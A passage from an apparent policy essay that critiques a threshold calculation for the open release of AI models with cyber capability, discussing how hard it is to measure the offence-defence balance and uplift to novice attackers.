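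The fifth is hard even to define. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, another 2025 paper, shows that people use "offence-defence balance" to mean relative spending, damage, difficulty and several other things, and questions whether deciding which side it favours is very useful. Commey's threshold calculation reduces the balance to a single ratio of harm caused to harm prevented, so two reviewers could enter different values simply because they were measuring different things.

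The fourth probably matters most to the dispute over public release, because opportunistic attackers gain the most in the one-year example and have the largest effect on controlled access in the simulations. It is also among the hardest to measure before a release. Researchers could assign people with little hacking experience to use an open model, a closed model with its usual safeguards, or no model, and compare what they achieve on a cyber range. The comparison would show how much the open model helps a novice, but not how many novices would choose to attack someone.
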